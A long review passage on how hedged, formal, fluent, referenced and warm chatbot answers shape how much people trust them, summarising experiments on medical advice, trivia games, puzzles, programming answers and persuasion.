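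The effect was much smaller in the largest of these experiments. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one exchange with a chatbot about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and most participants also saw a cue that its confidence was high or low. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated answers with a high-confidence cue 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The randomly assigned cue therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Many participants missed serious errors, and one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

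This experiment signalled confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage, or wording accompanied by icons for the sources. In the wording condition, for example, an answer might close by remarking that not many sources listed the same instructions. The effect of high or low confidence did not differ detectably between the four kinds of cue. The percentages were far apart, at 85% for high confidence and 30% for low, yet answers with low-confidence cues still scored above the midpoint of the scale on average. The effect was smaller than in the medical experiment, perhaps partly because each person saw only one answer. Participants in the medical experiment saw hedged and plain answers side by side, which made the hedges easier to notice.

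At the other extreme, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that hedges almost completely determined whether people relied on an AI's reply. They told 25 participants that an AI agent was helping them with trivia about obscure capital cities. For each question, participants saw only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.

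Two differences in design may explain why this result differs from that of the medical experiment, where participants still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues hid the answers, so their participants had only the phrase to go on. The choices also differed. Someone who looks up a hedged medical answer and finds it was right ends up agreeing with the AI, even though the hedge made them check. In Marvin's game, the same caution counts as not relying on the AI.

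The game can also exaggerate small changes in belief. In later experiments with Marvin, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. If a player thinks that the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from relying on it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. A hedge that lowered a player's belief from 55% to 45% would reverse their choice, while one that lowered it from 95% to 60% would not change it at all. What people do after reading a hedge is therefore an unreliable guide to how much their belief has changed.

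Participants relied on Marvin's plain replies, such as "The answer is", as often as on replies that opened by expressing certainty, nearly 90% of the time in both cases. This fits van Elswyk's view that a plain statement signals knowledge. Models seldom hedge unless asked to, so readers take most of their answers as confident, and a hedge usually lowers trust that starts out high.

### Whether candour earns extra trust

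If hedges make a model seem candid, people should trust its plain answers more once they have seen it hedge. The medical experiment allows a direct test of this because some participants saw plain answers from an AI that hedged half the time, while others saw the same answers from an AI that never hedged.

When the AI's plain answer was wrong, participants were right 33.0% of the time if the AI never hedged, 43.6% if it hedged other answers in the first person, and 32.8% if it hedged them impersonally. Neither hedging group did clearly worse than the group that saw no hedges, so hedging does not appear to have lent the plain answers extra credibility. Participants in the first-person group were, if anything, more suspicious of plain wrong answers.

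Participants may have trusted plain, correct answers slightly more when the AI hedged elsewhere. They were right about 93% and 95% of the time after such answers, compared with 88.5% when the AI never hedged. But Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, and trusting a correct answer more does no harm.

In a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, participants also gave the AI similar average ratings for ability, good intentions and integrity whether it had hedged or not. Their willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it hedged in the first person. One participant called it "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, which is close to what Gaertig and Simmons found with human advisers. Participants were also more likely to attribute a first-person hedge to the AI's own limitations, and an impersonal one to a hard question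 or conflicting sources.

More than half of the 186 people who had seen hedges said the AI hedged because it couldn't answer a particular question. Only a few gave reasons that might weaken the warning, such as that the AI wanted to seem thoughtful, that its makers were avoiding liability, or that it added a caveat to all medical advice.

The experiment *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("The dual effects of expressing uncertainty in human–machine interaction", 2025) had similar results. Its 547 participants discussed a controversial scientific issue with a language model. When the model's statements were highly uncertain, participants trusted the information and its source less, and saw greater risks and smaller benefits in the technology under discussion. Any credit they gave the model for candour did not outweigh these effects.

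Some people do see hedging as a sign of candour when they have time to reflect. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users before running their experiment, and one took a low-confidence label to mean "we want to let you at least know we're trying". Another thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Honest labelling could then lead to over-trust, because people would skip checking the answers that carry no warning. But this was one person's reaction to a design on a screen, and the medical experiment found no such effect on wrong answers.

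### Turning doubt into better decisions

Lower trust is only an improvement if people make better decisions as a result. In the medical experiment they did, but only by getting closer to what they could have managed without the AI:

| Share of participants' answers that were right | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
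| First-person hedges on half of the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half of the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

The middle column includes both plain and hedged wrong answers. When the wrong answer was hedged, participants were right 52.0% of the time in the first-person group and 48.0% in the impersonal group. These rates are higher than with plain wrong answers but well below the 64.7% that people reached with no AI, so wrong answers misled people even when they opened with a hedge such as "I'm not sure".

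The AI did harm largely because participants used it instead of doing other research. In the group without the AI, 92.9% said they had based their answers on an internet search, compared with 19.1% of the group whose AI never hedged. Hedges reversed a little of this effect. In the first-person group, participants reported doing a search on 34.1% of the questions where the AI hedged and 23.0% of those where it didn't. Several wrote that they had opened the AI's links or gone to Google because the AI sounded unsure.

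Hedges can also lead people to ask the AI more questions. In the Chinese experiment, participants' conversations had more turns when the model expressed more uncertainty, even though they trusted it less. Further questions may bring out reasons and sources that a reader can check. But a model may well repeat an error when asked again, so questioning it further is less reliable than checking an independent source.

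Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in the medical experiment at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right. The hedges still helped, because the AI was wrong half of the time and people trusted it far too much. Almost anything that made them warier would have helped. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm.

The results for impersonal hedges show how. On questions where the AI was right, participants' accuracy was 94.8% after a plain answer and 83.1% after a hedged one, a loss of 11.7 points. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of questions, adding a hedge at random changes accuracy by

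15.2*e* − 11.7(1 − *e*) points.

The net effect is positive only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, readers would lose about nine points. First-person hedges did less harm on right answers in this comparison, and their net effect would be positive above an error rate of about 30%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people would probably respond differently to an AI they knew to be reliable. But they show why the gain in this experiment doesn't justify putting "I'm not sure" in front of every answer.

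### Placing hedges on the right answers

A hedge does more good if it falls mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues first measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's ordinary explanations. For answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, the models' internal confidence separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the explanations but not the confidence reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

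The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. Different participants had seen the same answer in "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions, so the researchers could keep only the ratings where the wording fit. These were the "not sure" ratings for answers with confidence below one threshold, the "sure" ratings for answers above a higher threshold, and the "somewhat sure" ratings for answers in between. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

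In the experiments with multiple-choice exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these choices more accurate. Participants could see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time in those cases.

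The simulation is also limited because nobody actually used a model that hedged in this way. People who had learned that its hedges were reliable might have relied on them more. Still, the contrast with the medical experiment makes sense, because people who doubt an answer can check it if they can search the web, but may only be able to guess if they have to pick another option from a list of four.

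Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of people telling an AI model, GPT-4.1, how to rebuild a pattern from puzzle pieces. The people could see the pattern but not the pieces or the model's board, so an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left" could fit several pieces without their knowing. The model often picked a wrong piece without mentioning any doubt, and in the turns chosen for the experiment it was right only 36% of the time.

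The researchers asked 210 people in the UK to take the place of the person giving instructions. For each of the model's moves, they estimated how likely it was to be right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Some saw the model's original messages, and others saw one of four altered versions:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
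|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a description of the piece chosen | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description of the piece helped because participants could compare it with the instruction. Hedges only on wrong moves helped further, and brought participants about level with those who could see the board. But nobody could build a model that hedges like this, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges.

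For a version that could work in practice, they asked the model to estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever its probabilities were widely spread. Participants noticed these hedges just as readily and thought the model sounded much less confident, but they were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who had seen only the description. If accepting a right move and not accepting a wrong one both count as good decisions, the figures in the table give about 56% good decisions with the description alone, 67% with perfectly placed hedges and 54% with the model's own.

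The harm seems to have come mainly from hedges on right moves. Hedges triggered by the model's uncertainty lowered acceptance of right moves from 87% to 49%, and of wrong moves from 57% to 41%. The experiment was too small to be sure of either drop, but hedging a right answer can evidently do a lot of harm, since people would otherwise have been very likely to accept it.

This was a severe test of a model's own hedges. The model placed 42 hedges, 29 of them (69%) on wrong moves. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, random placement would have done almost as well. The model's stated probabilities separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance in these turns, but had an AUC of 0.65 over the full set of recordings. A model that was better at identifying its own errors would probably get results between those from this model's hedges and those from perfect ones.

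The puzzle experiment also bears on whether hedges make unhedged messages more credible. Perfectly placed hedges covered only about half of the wrong moves, so participants still saw some errors without a warning. They accepted 37% of these, compared with 51% when there were no hedges. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of the errors it had failed to flag rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, which could easily be chance. Seeing some hedges may make people more watchful in general, or less watchful when no hedge appears, but neither effect is well established.

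### What readers learn from experience

People who use the same model repeatedly can learn how far to trust its wording if they find out when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having participants play 50 rounds of Marvin's game and telling them after each round whether they had chosen well. In one version, Marvin expressed certainty only when it was right and doubt only when it was wrong. In early rounds, participants relied on its certain replies 94% of the time and its doubtful ones 7% of the time. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and nearly 1%.

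In another version, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and its wording was accurate from then on. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. They never fully regained their trust in its wording. In a third version, Marvin expressed doubt about five right answers instead. Participants made the right choice only 66% of the time in the early rounds but 98% in the later ones, about as often as if Marvin's wording had been accurate all along.

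The comparison suggests that the harm from needless hedges ends when the hedging does, while the harm from confident errors lasts longer. Confident errors also changed how people read hedges. After seeing Marvin give confident wrong answers, participants relied on its doubtful replies 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the experiment without feedback, even though every one of those replies was wrong. Each version had only 25 people, before the researchers filtered out the lowest scorers, so this is weak evidence for a shift of a few percentage points. But it makes sense that readers who can't trust "I'm certain" would also stop trusting "I'm not sure".

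Warren and colleagues measured people's trust before and after they learned whether a single answer was right. Beforehand, trust depended slightly on which kind of cue people had seen. Afterwards, the kind of cue made no detectable difference, but correctness made a very large one. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong.

When an answer turned out to be wrong, trust fell further if the cue had signalled high confidence, as Tenney and colleagues had found with witnesses who were sure of a mistaken detail. This may be partly because people had trusted the confident answers more to begin with and so had more trust to lose.

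Outside an experiment, nobody tells users the right answer. They may discover that a recipe or a piece of code was wrong when it fails, but someone who copies a wrong date into an essay may never find out. Users who can't check an answer need hedges most, yet they are also the least likely to learn how reliably the model's hedges signal errors.

### When hedged answers are over-trusted

A hedge can lower trust and still leave it too high. Participants in the medical experiment agreed with 71% to 73% of hedged answers and 80% to 85% of plain ones, although only half of the answers in each group were right. They would have agreed with some of these answers without the AI, so the figures overstate how much they relied on it. But the pattern matches the earlier example of a reader who trusts all answers too much, but hedged ones less than plain ones. Participants over-trusted hedged answers because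 they over-trusted the AI in general, and the hedges reduced that over-trust.

The worry about cautious answers centres on other readers, who take a hedge as a sign of care and trust the answer more. The clearest hint that such readers exist comes from Xu, Song and Lee, who had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model. The players trusted the model most, were most satisfied and performed best when it expressed medium uncertainty, rather than high or low, whether or not the model was accurate. If moderate hedging raises trust even in an inaccurate model, then tone is leading people to trust answers more than their accuracy justifies.

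Xu and colleagues' result may not show that mild hedges earn extra trust. They describe their medium level as "expressed in plain text", which suggests that it may have been a suggestion with no marker of certainty or doubt. If so, the players preferred a plain statement to both a hedge and a boast such as "I'm sure that". They also performed better with the medium wording, so the extra trust did not obviously hurt them.

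A hedge on only one detail of a long answer might also raise trust, by implying that the rest is reliable. Readers would be drawing the same conclusion about candour, but within one answer instead of across several. The experiments on hedged answers applied the hedge to the whole answer, so they can't show whether this happens.

The strength of the hedge probably matters most. Most of the evidence that hedges lower trust comes from studies of "I'm not sure", which is about as strong as a hedge can be while still giving an answer. Research on human speakers suggests that "probably" and "more likely" lower trust in a speaker much less, and a mild hedge could in principle make a source seem careful while weakening the claim only slightly. Kim and colleagues warn that someone spreading false information could use hedges to make it more persuasive. To test whether mild hedges have this effect,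 researchers would have to compare them with plain statements of the same claims and check how often each kind of answer is right.

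## Formal and fluent answers

Hedges mostly lower trust, so cautious wording alone can't explain why people so readily believe a chatbot's wrong answers. Another possible reason is that models write nearly everything in clean, professional prose, which readers may take as a sign of good information.

Studies of polish often mix formality with three other things. Technical vocabulary is the use of a field's own terms. Grammatical fluency is the absence of mistakes and awkward joins. Orderly layout includes headings, lists and neat references. A writer can change any of them and leave the claim almost untouched:

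| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (casual and plain) | Taking ibuprofen a lot can push up your blood pressure. |
| Formal register | Frequent use of ibuprofen can raise a patient's blood pressure. |
| Technical vocabulary | Taking ibuprofen a lot can make you hypertensive. |
| Broken grammar | Taking ibuprofen a lot, it can pushing up your blood pressure. |
| Orderly layout | Drug: ibuprofen. Use: frequent. Effect: higher blood pressure. |

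Writing can be technical without being formal, as texts between two doctors may be. But a chatbot's answer tends to be formal, fluent and tidy at once, so an experiment that compares it with a forum post can't show which of these traits readers responded to.

### Ease of reading and signs of expertise

Psychologists also use "fluency" to mean *processing fluency*, the ease with which a reader takes in a text, whatever the reason. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people judged short statements about which country a town was in. They were somewhat more likely to call a statement true when the colour of the print made it easy to read. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), on the use of language models to simulate societies, draws on this research to argue that people mistake a model's coherent prose for sound reasoning. According to the paper, this mistake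 is likely to be worst when the subject is complex and feedback is slow, as in debates about policy. Long conversations are also risky, because each sentence can follow smoothly from the last while the account as a whole drifts.

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) gives fluency and coherence an even larger role. It argues that users rely on them as primary shortcuts for deciding what to trust, and that such surface cues matter more to users than transparency or accountability. Both papers reason from earlier research, and neither measures how much fluent wording increases belief.

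The other explanation is that professional style suggests expertise. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, people who can't assess a health claim may rely on professional language, a clinical appearance or an institution's name, all of which AI systems can easily copy. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a chatbot can blend strong evidence, weak evidence and its own guesses in a single paragraph. The prose is equally smooth for all three, so the reader can't tell them apart.

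Judging people by their prose can be reasonable. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* used data from 299 attempts to repeat published studies and found that a study's wording helped to predict whether its result would hold up, even after controlling for its design and results. The studies that held up used more confident, detailed and complex language, perhaps because the researchers knew that they had found something solid.

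The link between good writing and accuracy may not hold for chatbots. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge to those strategies. Some invented numbers show how a useful strategy can become misleading. Suppose that half the answers on a web forum are right, and that 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones read well. An answer that reads well then has about a 62% chance of being right (80 ÷ 130). Suppose a chatbot is also right half the time, but 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones read well. Its answers that read well then have only a 50.5% chance of being right. Someone who trusts them as much as the forum's will overestimate the chance that they are right by about 11 percentage points, and this will affect nearly every answer the chatbot gives.

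The chatbot's rare clumsy answers would be a better guide. Under the same assumptions, they make up 4% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, so the odds of an error double when an answer is clumsy. Hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* showed roughly the same increase. But only three in a hundred of the chatbot's answers would be clumsy.

Both explanations predict that clean grammar raises trust. Their predictions differ for long words and jargon, which may make a writer seem more expert but also make the text harder to read.

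### Needlessly long words

The best-known test of how long words affect readers' judgements of a writer is *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006). It reports that most undergraduates admit to complicating their vocabulary to seem intelligent. But when three experiments varied the complexity of texts, readers judged the writers of the more complex versions to be less intelligent.

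One of the experiments used sociology dissertation abstracts full of long words. As Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent* describes it, the researchers replaced every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest entry in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Readers thought the writers of the simplified abstracts were more intelligent than those of the originals, according to Psychology in Action. An experimenter who inserts long words from a thesaurus will often pick ones that don't quite fit, and readers may mark the text down for that. In this experiment, the thesaurus words were in the simple version, and readers still preferred it.

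Oppenheimer attributed the effect to ease of reading. A further experiment that changed only the font supported this explanation. Readers judged an author less intelligent when the font was hard to read.

These results count against the idea that heavy prose automatically impresses people, but they don't settle the question for AI answers. Readers were judging how clever a human author was, and someone can find an author pompous and still believe the author's facts. The long words were also needless. "Utilise" means the same as "use", whereas a doctor would choose the word "hypertensive", so it might suggest expertise.

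### Formality in chatbot answers

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) is more relevant to the question. Its 360 participants each used one of eight chatbots, whose wording varied in three ways: an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, a more or less authoritative manner, and rational or emotional reasoning. Neither the authoritative manner nor the rational reasoning affected how much people trusted the chatbot, but pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points. The eight chatbots differed more in how competent they seemed than in how much people trusted them.

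The experiment had only about 45 people per chatbot, so it could have missed a small effect. The overall test for differences in trust fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). An authoritative manner is also not quite the same as a formal one, since either can occur without the other, as when a blunt friend speaks with authority.

Perceived competence seems to matter more than warmth or seeming human when people decide whether to rely on a chatbot. *Rel-A.I* (2024) tested how a chatbot's greeting affects people's willingness to rely on it. Perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance, compared with 7% for warmth and 6% for how human the chatbot seemed. This is consistent with people inferring expertise from style and then acting on it. But these are correlations between people's impressions and their choices, and someone already inclined to rely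 on a chatbot may also rate it as more competent.

A pilot for the same study suggests that the subject of a question can also matter. When a reply opened with a mildly confident phrase such as "I think", people relied on it 58% of the time in accounting and 52% in law or trivia. Reliance was not clearly higher for technical subjects in general, since law is technical too. The researchers thought accounting and clinical questions had calculation in common. An experimenter comparing a technical answer with a plain one therefore has to keep the question the same.

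*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of formality in real conversations. American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then rated the credibility of the claims and of ChatGPT's responses. Wang used automated classifiers to score the responses for formality, positive or negative tone, bias and semantic richness, among other traits. Differences between readers explained most of the variation in perceived credibility. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger found the information more credible.

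After Wang accounted for these differences, positive tone and semantic richness were still associated with higher credibility. Wang does not list formality among the traits with such a link. This is mild evidence against the worry about formal answers, but the result would probably have been weak even if formality matters. ChatGPT probably answered most people in a similar register, and a trait that hardly varies can't explain why some readers believed the answers more than others did. Participants' questions also influenced the answers, so tone and credibility could be linked because both depended on what people asked.

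Formality may also help in some settings and hurt in others. *Chatbots language design* (2021) found that register significantly affected how people rated a chatbot's conversation, and warned that a chatbot with the wrong register risks losing credibility. A lawyerly tone might suit a question about a lease but seem out of place in a recipe. If so, an experiment that averaged the ratings from both settings could find no effect.

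In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that people judged information more credible in a conversation than in an online encyclopaedia. An encyclopaedic style is therefore not always more credible, though the two formats differ in more than register.

Language models can detect a difference in style without acting on it. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), models playing a hidden-identity game could identify which speakers had a restricted range of language, but did not trust them less.

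There is much less evidence on formality than on hedging. A researcher can add a hedge to an answer without changing any other word, but changing the formality means rewriting the whole text, which tends to alter its length, warmth and difficulty too. A good test in legal advice might give tenants the same answer about a deposit in two styles, one like a solicitor's letter and the other like a text from a friend. The two versions would need to be the same length, with the same hedges and equally familiar words. Some of the answers would have to be wrong, so that the researchers could see whether formality makes people accept errors in particular or only makes them more likely to accept any answer.

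### Expert style and expert names

Researchers have isolated the effect of named credentials more clearly, because a title is easy to add or remove. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), participants rated medical posts on the social network X as more credible when the sender's display name included a professional title. Two different titles had about the same effect. A link to scientific support made no detectable difference.

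*Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* varied only the description of an author. Some readers were told that the author had a long academic career in the subject, and others that the author had no academic background but came from a town that had flooded. Everyone read the same text, written by ChatGPT, which claimed that nature-based measures alone were enough to prevent natural disasters. How credible readers found it depended on the author's described academic expertise.

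These experiments show that readers use expertise as a cue, and the second shows that they do so even when the prose stays the same. They don't show that readers infer expertise from the prose. A chatbot that writes like a doctor is still labelled a chatbot, which can make it less persuasive. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which 543 people read corrections of health misinformation. The corrections worked better when they came from a government health authority than from a chatbot or an unnamed source.

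The same review reports a study by Xie and Li that complicates the idea that sober prose hides errors. Their 120 participants had more trouble detecting AI-generated health news when it came from an authoritative source, but a rational framing made misleading content easier to identify. This may be because a reasoned argument gives readers something to check, which a source's authority does not.

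### Layout and references

A list of references looks like evidence even to readers who never check it. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked several chatbots for ten scientific references on health questions. The median completeness score for the reference lists was 40%, and none of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that did not exist.

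Readers do seem to trust answers more when they include such lists. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite earlier experiments in which references increased trust even when they were irrelevant or invented. Trust usually fell when people checked the references and found them wrong. In the medical posts on X, by contrast, a link made no difference. This may be because a single link in a short post is less conspicuous than a formatted bibliography, but the studies also differ in source, subject and measure.

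AI systems that read on a user's behalf are susceptible too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents adopted false conclusions 61.0% of the time when the misleading material looked like a scientific paper and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post.

Readers can also mistake length for thoroughness. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased readers' belief in answers without helping them spot errors.

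### Errors in polished prose

Programming questions are a harder test of whether polish wins trust, because the people asking often have some skill and can run the code. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time, but people trust it* (2024) reports on a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. About 52% of the answers contained misinformation, yet people tended to trust them, partly because they were polite and well-spoken. The models have improved a lot since then, so the error rate is dated. The reasons people gave for their trust may still apply, though people don't always know why they trusted something. Politeness may not be the cause, since Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that a polite chatbot made people less likely to fall for its errors.

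Most users say they catch errors by looking at the content of an answer. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users said they had come across a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. Of those who had, 58% said they recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

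In such answers, users can report only the errors they caught. They are most likely to overlook errors in good prose on subjects they don't know, so these errors are the most likely to be missing from the survey. Another 14% of the users weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

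## Warm and conversational answers

The people who trusted ChatGPT's faulty programming answers liked the answers' politeness as well as their polish. Friendliness could cause problems if it makes readers believe an answer more readily, or if training a model to be friendly makes its answers worse. Researchers test the first possibility by showing people the same answers in different tones, and the second by comparing a model's answers before and after training it to be warmer.

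### Agreeing with a friendly chatbot's errors

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil for plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer. Three answers were right and three were wrong, in a random arrangement. For the plant question, the chatbot chose either Colombia, the right answer, or Venezuela. Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw warm rewrites of them, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI system, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

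The researchers estimated the effect of warmth on several outcomes:

| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 0.057 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.347 |
| Answering correctly overall | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| Sending the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.388 |
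| Opening another AI source | 0.24 | 0.751 |
| Opening an ordinary web page | −0.59 | 0.502 |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds, so 0.72 means that warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by *e*^0.72, or about 2. Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9.

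Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because only that one passed the usual threshold for significance, but the coefficient for right answers was almost as large. Most likely, warmth made people somewhat more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, which does harm when the chatbot is wrong and good when it is right.

Participants agreed more with wrong answers but were not detectably less accurate. This is partly because each question had four options, so someone who picked Venezuela because the chatbot was friendly might otherwise have picked a different wrong country. The experiment could also have missed a modest drop in accuracy.

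Warmth had no detectable effect on checking either. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. When the researchers asked how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its manner, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works indirectly, by making people more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict, without their noticing. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how much the sources conflicted, and people may have noticed an influence without mentioning it. The researchers had predicted more agreement with the warm chatbot, which makes that finding more credible than a chance discovery among many tests, but it still needs to be replicated.

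The difference in warmth between the two chatbots was also fairly small. Participants rated the warm one 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

### When warmth makes an argument less persuasive

In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) got a different result when the chatbot was arguing a case. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They did both again after talking to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

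The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but in four styles that combined two features. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with emojis and praise for the question. Its answers were either general or contextualised, with analogies from the participant's own work, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone reduced this effect by about 7 points. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that personal references may fit a warm manner but seem odd in a neutral one. They also suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise and tailoring looked like attempts to persuade. They did not test any of these explanations.

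Participants' decisions varied much less between styles than their confidence did. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between styles. Style also had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the assistant. Many people followed the AI over the experts even when it wasn't friendly.

Praise and emojis were associated with more agreement in one experiment and less persuasion in the other. The tasks may explain the difference, because people who want to know a fact have little reason to distrust a cheerful answer, while people hearing one side of a dispute may see compliments as an attempt to persuade them. The flood scenario had no correct answer, so it can't show whether warmth makes people accept errors.

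### Greetings, names and a game of trust

Making a chatbot seem warmer usually increases people's reliance on it less than one might expect. In one experiment in *Rel-A.I*, 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents that expressed confidence in the same ways. One agent also opened half of its replies with a friendly phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!" The greetings raised the agent's perceived warmth by 33% on average and its perceived competence by 8%, but raised people's reliance on it by only 1.7%.

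Even "I'm happy to help!", which raised perceived warmth by 49%, increased reliance by only 2.9%. "I can assist you with that" did the least for warmth and made the agent seem less human, yet it increased reliance by 1.7%. The small effect is more informative because players saw only the opening words, as in Marvin's game, so friendliness should have influenced them unusually strongly. The result doesn't show whether warmth makes a particular wrong answer more convincing.

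The largest of these experiments found no overall effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers separately varied the chatbot's design and its social manner. The more humanlike design included a name, an informal tone, emojis and varied response times, while the social manner was either factual or warm and empathetic.

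Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. They entrusted almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike. The experiment was large enough to rule out a fairly small average difference (a fifth of a standard deviation). Participants wrote more to the humanlike chatbot and rated it as more humanlike, but they did not find it more competent or intelligent. This fits *Rel-A.I*, where reliance was tied more closely to perceived competence than to warmth.

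An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that combined a humanlike design with a factual manner. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are only suggestive. Giving a chatbot points in a game also differs from believing what it says about a medicine, and small talk about food contains few errors for people to accept.

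Friendliness may sometimes protect readers, as politeness did in the experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin. Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that warmth reliably makes people trust AI more. The evidence that warmth makes people accept more wrong answers comes from a few hard questions with conflicting sources, where people most need to judge an answer well.

### False health advice in a conversational style

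A conversational answer responds to the user as a partner in a discussion, but need not be especially friendly. *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment* (Bayer, 2024) reports that, in experiments by Anderl and colleagues, people trusted the same text more when it was presented as a conversation than as an encyclopaedia.

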